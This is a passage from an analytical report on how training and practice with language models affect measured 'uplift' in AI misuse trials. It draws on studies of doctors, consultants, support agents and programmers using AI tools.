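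A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. The models therefore succeeded about a quarter less often in conversation than when given the full scenario, largely because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later.

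The larger loss came afterwards, when participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. A correct suggestion often appeared alongside wrong ones that looked just as plausible. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

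Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results on each scenario did not predict the human results. Developers therefore cannot safely use simulated novices to find out how real novices would perform with a model.

This experiment differs from misuse in several ways. It used symptoms of common conditions, which ordinary websites cover well, and models from 2024. Participants earned £2.25 to work on an imaginary problem. Someone planning an attack has more reason to ask follow-up questions, but also starts with a problem that nobody has written up as an exam question. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first account and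 the tidy case that a benchmark supplies. In medicine, closing that gap is the doctor's job. The paper cites a study of 80 outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

### Poor questions, distrust and poor checking

If people using a model score lower than the model alone, they may be writing bad prompts. They may also be rejecting good answers or failing to tell good answers from bad ones, or the test may overstate the model's ability.

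In the medical experiment, the gap between the model alone and people using it was far larger on the free-text question (about 60 points) than on the multiple-choice one (about 12). Part of that difference may come from the marking. A free-text answer counted as correct if any listed condition was right, so longer lists had more chances, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gap exists mostly because multiple-choice tests flatter the model by defining the problem and listing the possible answers, which is much of the work in real life.

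Bad prompts probably don't explain most of the gap in the Scale AI trial, since a participant could have come close to the model's own score by pasting in the question and copying the reply. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify what participants wrote about their work. By that classification, 81% of those with models had at some point asked for a direct answer, 83% had tried to verify what a model told them, and 52% had expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This pattern suggests under-reliance, or giving too little weight to advice that is usually right.

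Checking a model's answer against a research paper is good practice for an expert, but a novice who only half understands the paper may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In one participant's notes, two models disagree about a detail of a virology question, and the participant turns to outside research to settle it. Whether the participant then gets the right answer depends on how well they can read that research.

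Trusting the model more would not always help, however. The link between deference and success is a correlation, and it comes from tests on which the models did much better than the participants. In the medical experiment, two in three of the model's suggestions were wrong, so participants who accepted all of them would have made many errors. Participants in the Scale AI trial were already overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% in the control arm.

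Practice with models should improve a person's questions, and it may teach them when a model is reliable. But judging a particular answer often requires knowledge of the subject, which someone new to it lacks, however good they are with chatbots. Some of the gap between people using a model and the model alone may therefore persist among attackers who are practised with models, so the model's own score is not a safe estimate of their performance. It isn't a strict upper limit either, because a person can combine several models, search the web and notice mistakes.

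### The same pattern in earlier experiments

The gap predates today's chatbots. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and most used older kinds of AI. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

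When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In the same experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that whether people know when to overrule the AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves.

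Like the people judging hotel reviews, a subject novice with a strong model is using an AI that is better at the task than they are. In the 2024 analysis, this was also the situation in which people gained most from AI (g = 0.74). Large uplift therefore occurs under the same conditions in which people waste the most help, so a trial can find a big effect and still underestimate what the model could have done for its users.

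The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Most of the Scale AI questions involve choosing from fixed options, whereas planning an attack is closer to creating something. The gap on multiple-choice biology questions may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in planning.

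The pattern persists with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each automated stage, and experiments that test the AI alone may differ from the rest. But the new analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

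Neither analysis shows that the gap is permanent, because few of the experiments gave people a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people with AI did about as well as, or slightly better than, whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they did worse (g = −0.17).

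The difference between those two figures is uncertain, and no experiment in the set varied feedback while holding everything else constant. The difference was clearer in studies where the AI also explained its advice. In those studies, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when there was no feedback (g = −0.31), and appeared to do better when there was feedback (g = 0.30). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

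The Scale AI trial gave participants plenty of explanations but, according to its published procedure, no feedback on whether the model was right. Attackers would get varying amounts of this feedback. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out quickly whether a step has worked, and so learns when to believe the model. But someone with only a written plan for biological work may not find out until they try it, and might judge the model's advice only about as well as the participants in these trials did.

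## Teaching participants to use the model before the trial

If trials underestimate uplift because participants are new to language models, researchers can teach them to use the model first. How well this works depends on what participants can learn in the time available. It also depends on which participants are taught, because some designs measure the combined effect of the lesson and the model.

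### What each design estimates

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that beginners succeed at a task 10% of the time with only the internet and 21% of the time when they also have a model. A course in using models raises their success rate with the model to 31%. Because the course uses examples from biology, it also teaches them a little about the subject, which raises their success rate without the model to 12%.

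| | Internet only | Internet and model |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 10% | 21% |
| Course | 12% | 31% |

A trial with no training measures a gain of 11 percentage points, the difference between the two figures in the top row. This is the right estimate for people who use the model with whatever skill they already have, and it requires no extra work. But the result can go out of date. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that even the same participants would perform differently after six months, because they would be more familiar with language models.

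If the researchers train only the model arm, they compare 31% with 10% and find a gain of 21 points. Untrained people would have gained 11 points from access alone, so the course accounts for the other 10. Two of those 10 points come from biology that people learned in the course and could have used without the model. The researchers cannot separate these effects because they never observe untrained people with the model or trained people without it. McCaslin and colleagues warn that training only one arm can inflate the result in this way.

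The combined figure can still be useful to a developer that wants to know what would happen if it released a model and people then learned to use it, since nobody would take a course on the model if it did not exist. Even then, the developer should exclude the two points that come from learning biology.

If the control arm is given a different lesson, the trial still measures the combined effect of being taught to use the model and having access to it. In *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, one group of doctors had five minutes of training in ChatGPT and then used it, while the other had five minutes of training in searching the medical literature and then used ordinary internet search.

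Training everyone before assignment avoids this. The researchers then compare the two figures in the bottom row, and the 19-point gain is the effect of access on people who have taken the course. Instructors cannot favour one arm, and anyone who drops out during the course does so before assignment. Hong and colleagues used this design for their four-hour training. The main drawback is that, with 100 people per arm, a four-hour course takes 800 hours of participants' time, half of it from people who will not use the model in the trial. Control participants who have just learned what a chatbot could do for them may also be more tempted to use one secretly.

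This design does not show whether the course helped, because there is no untrained group for comparison. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the course as well as access to the model, so that some participants were in each of the table's four cells. They would also need a much larger trial to tell whether the course changed the effect of access.

A practice period replaces some or all of the teaching with using the model on harmless problems. The trial then estimates uplift for people with that much practice. Participants probably learn more if they find out which of the model's answers were right, since people in the earlier experiments on working with AI got better results when they received such feedback. The practice problems are hard to choose because problems close to the real task also teach the subject, while problems from an unrelated field may not teach people where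 the model goes wrong in the trial's field.

Researchers can instead recruit people who already use models every day and may have far more skill than a short course could teach. Random assignment within this group gives a fair estimate for experienced users, but it does not show what a beginner would gain from the same experience, because people who choose to use models heavily may differ in other ways. McCaslin and colleagues note, for example, that an AI company's employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. People who depend on a model may also do unusually badly without it, which would exaggerate the measured uplift.

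A more elaborate option is to pair each novice with a skilled model operator, someone who is good at using language models but knows no more about the subject than the novice does. The operator questions the model while the novice does the work. Control participants need partners too, ideally skilled internet searchers, or the measured uplift will include the benefit of having a second person. This design could show close to the most that a model can help a novice, and it would represent an attacker with a capable accomplice. It represents an attacker working alone less well, and it needs twice as many people.

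### What practitioners recommend

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed several experts who had run uplift studies for an appendix to their reporting standard. Many had seen participants in the model arm use AI less than the researchers expected. For instance, participants may not realise that they can upload pictures of their laboratory work and ask the model for help with a problem. Most interviewees thought that when a study is meant to find the most a model can do, participants should have training, previous experience with such tools, or both. These are informed opinions, and the appendix contains no measurement of how much training helps.

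Some interviewees had seen the opposite problem, in which people with a model relied on it too much and forgot they could also search the internet. A lesson that just encouraged people to use the model more would help those who use it too little but could harm those who already rely on it too much.

Better tools can replace some of the teaching. The appendix suggests that participants may do better with several models that can check one another's work, or with a tool that sends live video from the laboratory bench to a model. But these tools also change what the trial measures. If participants use several companies' models, for example, the result is weak evidence about the risk from any one of them.

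The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues dealt with differences in participants' skill in several ways. Some measured skill to decide whom to recruit, and some gave introductory training. Others grouped participants by experience and randomised within each group (stratified randomisation), or adjusted for skill in the analysis.

Stratification matters most in a small trial. Suppose 10 of 40 participants are skilled users and a computer randomly divides the 40 into two equal arms. There is about a 27% chance that one arm will get at least seven of the ten. With stratification by skill, each arm would get five.

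Whichever method researchers choose, they need to say who the result applies to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template sentence for reporting results that names the population, the task, the kind of AI access and the study period, and adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. Researchers who gave participants four hours of training would then report an effect on novices with four hours of training, rather than on novices in general.

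### An experiment that randomised the instruction

Dell'Acqua and colleagues directly tested the effect of instruction in a 2023 experiment, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, to use GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 with an overview of how to prompt it. The overview consisted of videos and documents explaining and illustrating effective ways to use the model.

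About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, which the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 could do them well. The others advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer unless the user guided it.

| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
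| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe tasks, access to GPT-4 raised quality by 1.31 points, and the overview added about 0.17, which increased the uplift by 13%. This extra gain was statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was smaller and not significant when design students rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas. The overview made no clear difference to the number of tasks completed. If the experiment had included only the group without GPT-4 and the group with both GPT-4 and the overview, the measured gain would have been 1.48 points, and researchers could not have separated the overview's effect from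 GPT-4's.

On the brand case, both groups with GPT-4 did worse than the group without it, and those who received the overview appeared to do worst. The difference of 11 percentage points between the two GPT-4 groups is uncertain, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 22 points worse with the overview to 1 point better. But the consultants who received the overview also finished about five minutes sooner than those who had GPT-4 alone, a statistically significant difference.

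The overview may have made participants more willing to accept the model's answers. That would help on the shoe tasks, where the model was usually useful, and hurt on the brand case, where it was misleading. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it included only one task on which the model was misleading. Current models are also far stronger than GPT-4 and might solve the brand case easily. Still, every model is unreliable on some tasks, and a novice in a dangerous field may not recognise them. Training could therefore reduce measured uplift on a task where the model often gives bad advice.

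### Physicians trained before using a model

Two trials with physicians seem at first to show a much larger benefit from training. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The review notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

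The second trial ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes how researchers recruited 60 physicians trained in AI and randomly gave half of them access to a model. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, says the model was GPT-4o and the training lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise the model's mistakes. Among the 58 who finished, physicians with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

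The physicians in Pakistan also obtained a larger share of the available help. The model alone scored about 39 points higher than physicians without it, and physicians with it scored 27.5 points higher, so e was about 0.7. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but physicians with it scored only 2 points higher, so e was about 0.13.

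The 20 hours of training may explain this difference, but the trials also used different models, cases and physicians. The physicians in Pakistan scored much lower without a model, so they may have had more reason to accept its suggestions. Their trial randomised access to the model but not training, so it estimates uplift among trained physicians and cannot show how much of that uplift they would have had without the course. The trial's abstract nevertheless concludes that the result underscores a "critical need" for AI education. That may be correct, but supporting it would have required an untrained group with access to the model.

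Even after 20 hours of training, the physicians with the model left about 30% of its possible help unused. Telling them to accept every answer would not have been ideal either, because physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. In those cases, the model seems to have missed warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances. A novice in the subject would probably miss them too.

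Other medical studies leave the same question open. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later trial in Pakistan in which every physician had 20 hours of training and the researchers randomised whether the model's advice contained errors. The trial can show whether trained physicians are misled, but not whether training protects them, because it had no untrained group. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* found that physicians scored higher using AI after a course than they had before it. That study had no randomised comparison group, and its participants were volunteers who had completed both tests, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most physicians.

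It is also unclear what a course should teach. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* compared physicians by how much of a case they gave the chatbot, and no approach produced better scores than the others. But in the British experiment, members of the public often left out symptoms that the model needed. Physicians may already know which details matter. If so, lessons on supplying context would help people new to a subject more than experts.

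### How much a few hours can change

The earlier learning formula gives a rough estimate of how much teaching helps. If an hour of teaching raises e as much as an hour of use, a four-hour course raises the same beginner's e from 0.3 to 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.9. The table shows the success rate in a five-hour trial held after the course, on the task where perfect use of the model would raise success from 10% to 40%.

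| Training before the trial | Success with the model | Gain over the control arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11 points |
| 4 hours | 24% | 14 points |
| 4 hours, if teaching is twice as fast as practice | 26% | 16 points |
| 20 hours | 31% | 21 points |
| Enough to reach 0.9 | 37% | 27 points |

These hypothetical figures assume that the course teaches nothing about the subject, so the control arm stays at 10%. A four-hour course would have to teach several times faster than ordinary practice to bring beginners close to the last row.

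A short course should help most when participants are failing to use the model's basic features, which take minutes to learn, and least when they have to choose between plausible answers, a skill that takes months.

The consultant experiment is the only one of these studies that isolates the effect of instruction, and its 13% increase is a reasonable guide to how much brief teaching can help on tasks a model does well. Complete beginners might gain more than the consultants did, since they have more to learn. But these experiments don't justify treating people with a few hours of training as practised users. A trial could test the effect of longer training by randomly assigning participants in the model arm to receive none, four hours or 20 hours. If success kept rising with more training, even the best-trained participants' results would probably understate what a more practised attacker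 could do.

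## Learning curves in the gains from AI tools at work

Several studies have followed people using the same AI tool at work for months, much longer than a training course, which lasts hours. These studies can show whether the measured gain grows with practice.

Gains from an AI tool can grow over time for reasons other than learning, which can make the learning curve look steeper than it is. Developers may release better models over the same months. People who get little from the tool may stop using it, which raises the average among those who remain. Users may also move towards tasks that the tool does well.

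### Customer-support agents

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and served small businesses in the United States. An assistant that used one of OpenAI's GPT models followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations, marking those handled by the company's best agents.

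The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents had to take a three-hour online class before getting access, and only two people taught the classes, so members of the same team started at different times. This let the researchers compare each agent's change in output with the change among colleagues who did not have the tool. Managers decided who went first, so the order was not random, but the 22 agents who received the tool in an earlier randomised pilot showed similar gains.

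On average, agents with the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and did slightly worse on measures of quality. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 issues per hour, when the average before the tool was about two. Those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 issues per hour after two months, which took agents without it eight to ten months.

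Most of the gain from the tool appeared in the first month. It grew slightly in the second and then stayed about the same until the data ended, roughly five months after agents started using the tool. Over that time, agents followed more of its suggestions. The third who had followed the fewest at first had increased their rate by more than half by the fifth month. But the best agents increased their rate as quickly as everyone else, even though the tool slightly lowered the quality of their work, so following more suggestions does not necessarily mean using a model well.

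This study handles the rival explanations better than most. Chats went to whichever agent was free, so agents couldn't pick questions that suited the tool. The researchers compared agents with their own earlier performance, which limits the distortion from weaker agents leaving. Some distortion remains if those who gained least left first. Agents who started later, with an updated version of the model, gained about as much in their first month as earlier starters had in theirs.

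Practice with a model may still matter despite the flat curve, for two reasons. First, the data are monthly, and a full-time month is about 160 hours, so they can't show any learning that happened within the first days or weeks. Second, users had little to learn because the tool offered suggestions without being asked, whereas someone using a chatbot has to decide when to consult it, what to tell it and how to follow up.

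The agents also learned to work faster without the tool's suggestions, which became visible during outages lasting from a few minutes to a few hours. During outages, agents who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they handled chats more quickly. The improvement occurred among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that outages were rare and that the estimates are noisy.

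These agents had learned their job from the model, which is different from learning to use the model. A subject novice who spends months with a chatbot may likewise learn some of the subject, and would keep that knowledge after losing access. The outages also give some support to the worry that participants in the Scale AI trial used what they had learned from models when answering questions without them.

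The 15% figure may not apply even to other customer-service work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that an AI tool improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help them resolve more of the customers' problems. The tool also disrupted the work of the best agents.

### Experienced programmers and an unexpected slowdown

Programmers who use a chatbot or a coding assistant have to ask for what they want, so they have more to learn than the support agents did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 16 programmers run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The programmers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average.

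The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers gave them basic training and checked that they could use Cursor to edit their own code.

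Before starting, the programmers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This error is a strong reason to distrust studies that measure learning by asking people how much faster they have become.

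Almost all the programmers had used chatbots before, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. If unfamiliarity with Cursor had caused the slowdown, the effect should have faded as they practised. But the slowdown was about the same when the researchers left out up to the first eight tasks on which each person could use AI. The researchers also grouped tasks by how many hours the programmer had used Cursor by then, including time before the trial, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

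The original analysis showed a speed-up of about 25% for programmers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, but that group contained only one person. After the paper appeared, a second programmer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours beforehand. AI had slowed this person down, and including their tasks reduces the estimated speed-up for experienced users to roughly zero.

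Before that correction, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) had argued in a blog post that the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve is, because programmers who add AI to their usual way of working slow down while they learn. He pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, and that one of those who gained most from AI was also one of the most experienced with it.

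Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among programmers with similar or less experience of their tools, so inexperience can't easily explain why this trial's result differed. The outside forecasters also knew how experienced the participants were and still expected a large speed-up. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, and said the trial could not settle that.

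Rush gives the more convincing explanation of why the trial's result was unusual. The programmers knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. But Rush's first point doesn't show that practice is unimportant, since the earlier studies could also have underestimated what practised users would gain. With only 16 participants, the analysis by hours could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

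Rush also pointed out that heavy users may become worse at working without AI, which would exaggerate the measured speed-up. To distinguish this from learning, researchers need to check whether performance with AI has improved, as well as whether the gap between working with and without it has widened.

### The follow-up and the people who would not take part

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, and they submitted more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) published the results in February but said they were an unreliable guide to the true effect.

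| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning programmers appear to have gone from a large slowdown to a large speed-up. They had more time to practise, but the tools also improved, and many programmers began using AI agents that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. The experiment can't separate these causes. Returning programmers did better than new ones, as they would if practice helped, but the confidence intervals overlap widely and the two groups worked on different kinds of project.

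The people and tasks missing from the data are a more serious problem. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

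METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, because the people who expected to gain most from the tool stayed away from the experiment. Taking part meant giving up the tool for half of their tasks. Ordinary usage data has the opposite bias, since people who get little from the tool tend to leave, making the average gain among those who remain too high. Dropout can therefore make a learning curve look too steep or too flat, depending on who drops out.

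*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the experiment to explore how much this could matter. It starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and finds that the effect ranges from 5% to 25% depending on the context. Adjusting for the missing tasks and people raises the overall estimate to about 20%, although the author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure. If the adjusted estimate is roughly right, selection could have hidden more than half of the effect.

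It also became harder to measure how long a task had taken, because some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, as well as experiments in which researchers set the tasks. Researchers usually set the tasks in misuse trials already, so participants can't hold back the ones that suit AI. But people who depend on AI every day may still refuse to join a trial that could put them in the control arm, and their results would be the most informative about a practised attacker.

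### Following the same programmers for 28 months

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign of a gain that grows over many months. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The researchers had records of 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026, including logs of when each one used AI. They compared the change in each programmer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

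By April 2026, the average programmer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times. It combines a rise of about 12% when people started using AI with a further rise of about 31% associated with how much they had used it since. In a separate month-by-month analysis, output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of use, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine.

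The timing of these gains is unusual for a learning curve. Learning usually brings large gains first and smaller ones later, but here the gains barely changed between the third and sixth months and then rose sharply. A programmer who started in July 2025 would have reached the ninth month in April 2026, after Anthropic released two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The company's spending on Anthropic's coding tool also rose from $42 to $856 per programmer per month over that period. Stronger models and heavier use may explain the late rise better than greater skill does.

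He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. They estimated the jump in output after each new model's release, then did the same for August 2025, when no new model had come out. The false release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the estimates reflected a general upward trend. Two stricter analyses, which compared AI users only with people who had not yet started using AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these figures are too low because the method treats a company-wide rise in output in early 2026 as unrelated to AI.

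The departure of weaker programmers does not explain the company's overall rise in output, because the 246 people active throughout increased theirs even more, by 2.3 times. Programmers could, however, have raised their output by doing more of their work where AI helped most. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the company's code but by only 12% in older parts, where the estimate was not statistically significant. Programmers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in length.

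Another weakness in the link with accumulated use is that the researchers measured use by the number of lines of code AI had written for each person. Someone who produces more code for any reason, such as a busy project, also accumulates more of these lines, so the researchers rely on the direction of this result more than on its size.

Other studies that followed the same people over time are less informative. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used logs from programmers' code editors and found that AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, while non-users typed 75 more. But the programmers had chosen whether to use AI, and typing more doesn't necessarily mean getting more done. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 95 programmers twice, but it asked how productive they felt, which the METR trial showed to be a poor guide to actual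 productivity. METR (2026), reporting on its own survey, acknowledges that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) added studies of programming one at a time in order of publication and found that the average gain settled at a modest level (g = 0.331) and did not rise as models improved. It suggests that the size of the gain may not depend mainly on the model's ability or users' knowledge of AI. But a running average changes slowly as new studies are added. If 20 early studies found an effect of 0.3 and five recent ones found 0.5, the average would rise only to 0.34.

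### New and long-standing users of Claude

Usage data can cover far more people than any of these studies. In its Economic Index report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. A Claude model judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

Long-standing Claude users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. They also used Claude for more professional tasks and fewer personal ones. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after also controlling for the model, the type of use and the user's country.

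This comparison controls well for improvements in the models, because everyone used Claude in the same week and the last estimate adjusts for which version they chose. It also controls for the more obvious differences in tasks, though long-standing users may still bring easier or better-defined problems within the same category. Its main weakness is that it doesn't follow anyone over time. People who joined early may always have been better at using computers, and those who later gave up are missing from the data.

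Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. Nobody improves, but within six months 30% of the better users and 70% of the weaker ones leave. The better users then make up 70% of those who remain, and the average success rate is 74%, 4 points higher than for new users.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, one of the report's authors, as saying that the effect is stronger the longer people have used Claude. This could be because users learn, or because weaker users have had more time to leave. Anthropic acknowledges the problem of users leaving, as well as differences between early and late joiners, and expects to separate both from learning as it collects more data. A convincing test would follow people who joined in the same month and compare the early and late conversations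 of those who stayed.

The gap is small even if learning explains all of it. But most people ask a chatbot for things it does well even for beginners, so skill can make little difference. The gap could be larger on long, difficult tasks, where a user has to notice errors and change course many times.

### Why subject novices can gain most and model novices least

Workplace studies often report that inexperienced people gain most from AI. But the inexperienced support agents were new to the job, and they did not gain more because they were inexperienced with AI. Their larger gains therefore don't imply that a misuse trial of inexperienced people must show the highest uplift.

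Experience in the subject reduces how much a model can add, while experience with models increases how much of that possible gain a person obtains. Suppose anyone who used a model perfectly would succeed 70% of the time. If a subject novice succeeds 10% of the time alone and a specialist 50%, the model could add up to 60 percentage points for the novice but only 20 for the specialist. The share of this possible gain that a person obtains is e, which the table sets at 0.3 for someone new to models and 0.9 for a practised user.

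| | Success without the model | Gain if new to models | Gain if practised with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject novice | 10% | 18 points | 54 points |
| Specialist | 50% | 6 points | 18 points |

In the table, subject novices gain more than specialists with the same experience of models, and people new to models gain less than practised users with the same subject knowledge. A trial of subject novices who are also new to models would measure an 18-point gain, which is larger than the gain for specialists new to models but only a third of the gain for novices practised with models.

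The METR programmers were specialists with moderate AI experience, so a small gain would not have been surprising. The table is based on the assumption that a model never does harm, so it can't explain why they became slower. The support agents differed because their tool needed so little skill that even new users got much of the benefit.

The table also assumes that e doesn't depend on knowledge of the subject. But specialists can often describe a problem more precisely and spot a wrong answer sooner, which reduces the novices' advantage. This may be one reason He and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers.

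### What carries over to misuse trials

These studies make it likely that people get better at using AI tools over weeks or months, although none of them isolates that improvement from everything else that changed. In their fifth month, the support agents were still adjusting how much they relied on the tool. The programmers' output continued to rise for at least nine months, but the METR trial found no clear progress within the first 50 hours. A five-hour session is about 3% of a full-time working month, so a trial of that length would capture very little of any such improvement.

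In biology, an attacker may take longer than this to learn, because feedback on the model's advice comes much later than it does for a support agent or a programmer.

Researchers who run misuse trials should not count people as experienced just because they have used a chatbot. People who are new to the subject but have spent hundreds of hours using chatbots would better represent a practised attacker, though researchers may have to pay them well to join the control arm.

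The size of the workplace gains does not carry over to misuse trials. The workplace studies measure how much routine work people complete, whereas a misuse trial usually measures whether someone succeeds at a difficult task. Suppose a task has ten steps and practice raises a person's chance of completing each one from 80% to 90%. Their chance of completing all ten more than triples, from about 11% to 35%. But if one step is beyond the person even with the model's best help, practice leaves their chance of success at zero.

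## Trials of written attack planning lasting hours, days and weeks

In several misuse trials, participants have written a plan for a biological attack or answered questions about the steps involved. Nobody carries out the plan, so researchers can fit such a trial into an afternoon or spread it over weeks. The best-known published trials allowed five hours, two days and seven weeks. The seven-week trial found no significant uplift, although it should have found the most if lack of practice and lack of time were the main things limiting uplift.

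### Seven weeks in teams of three

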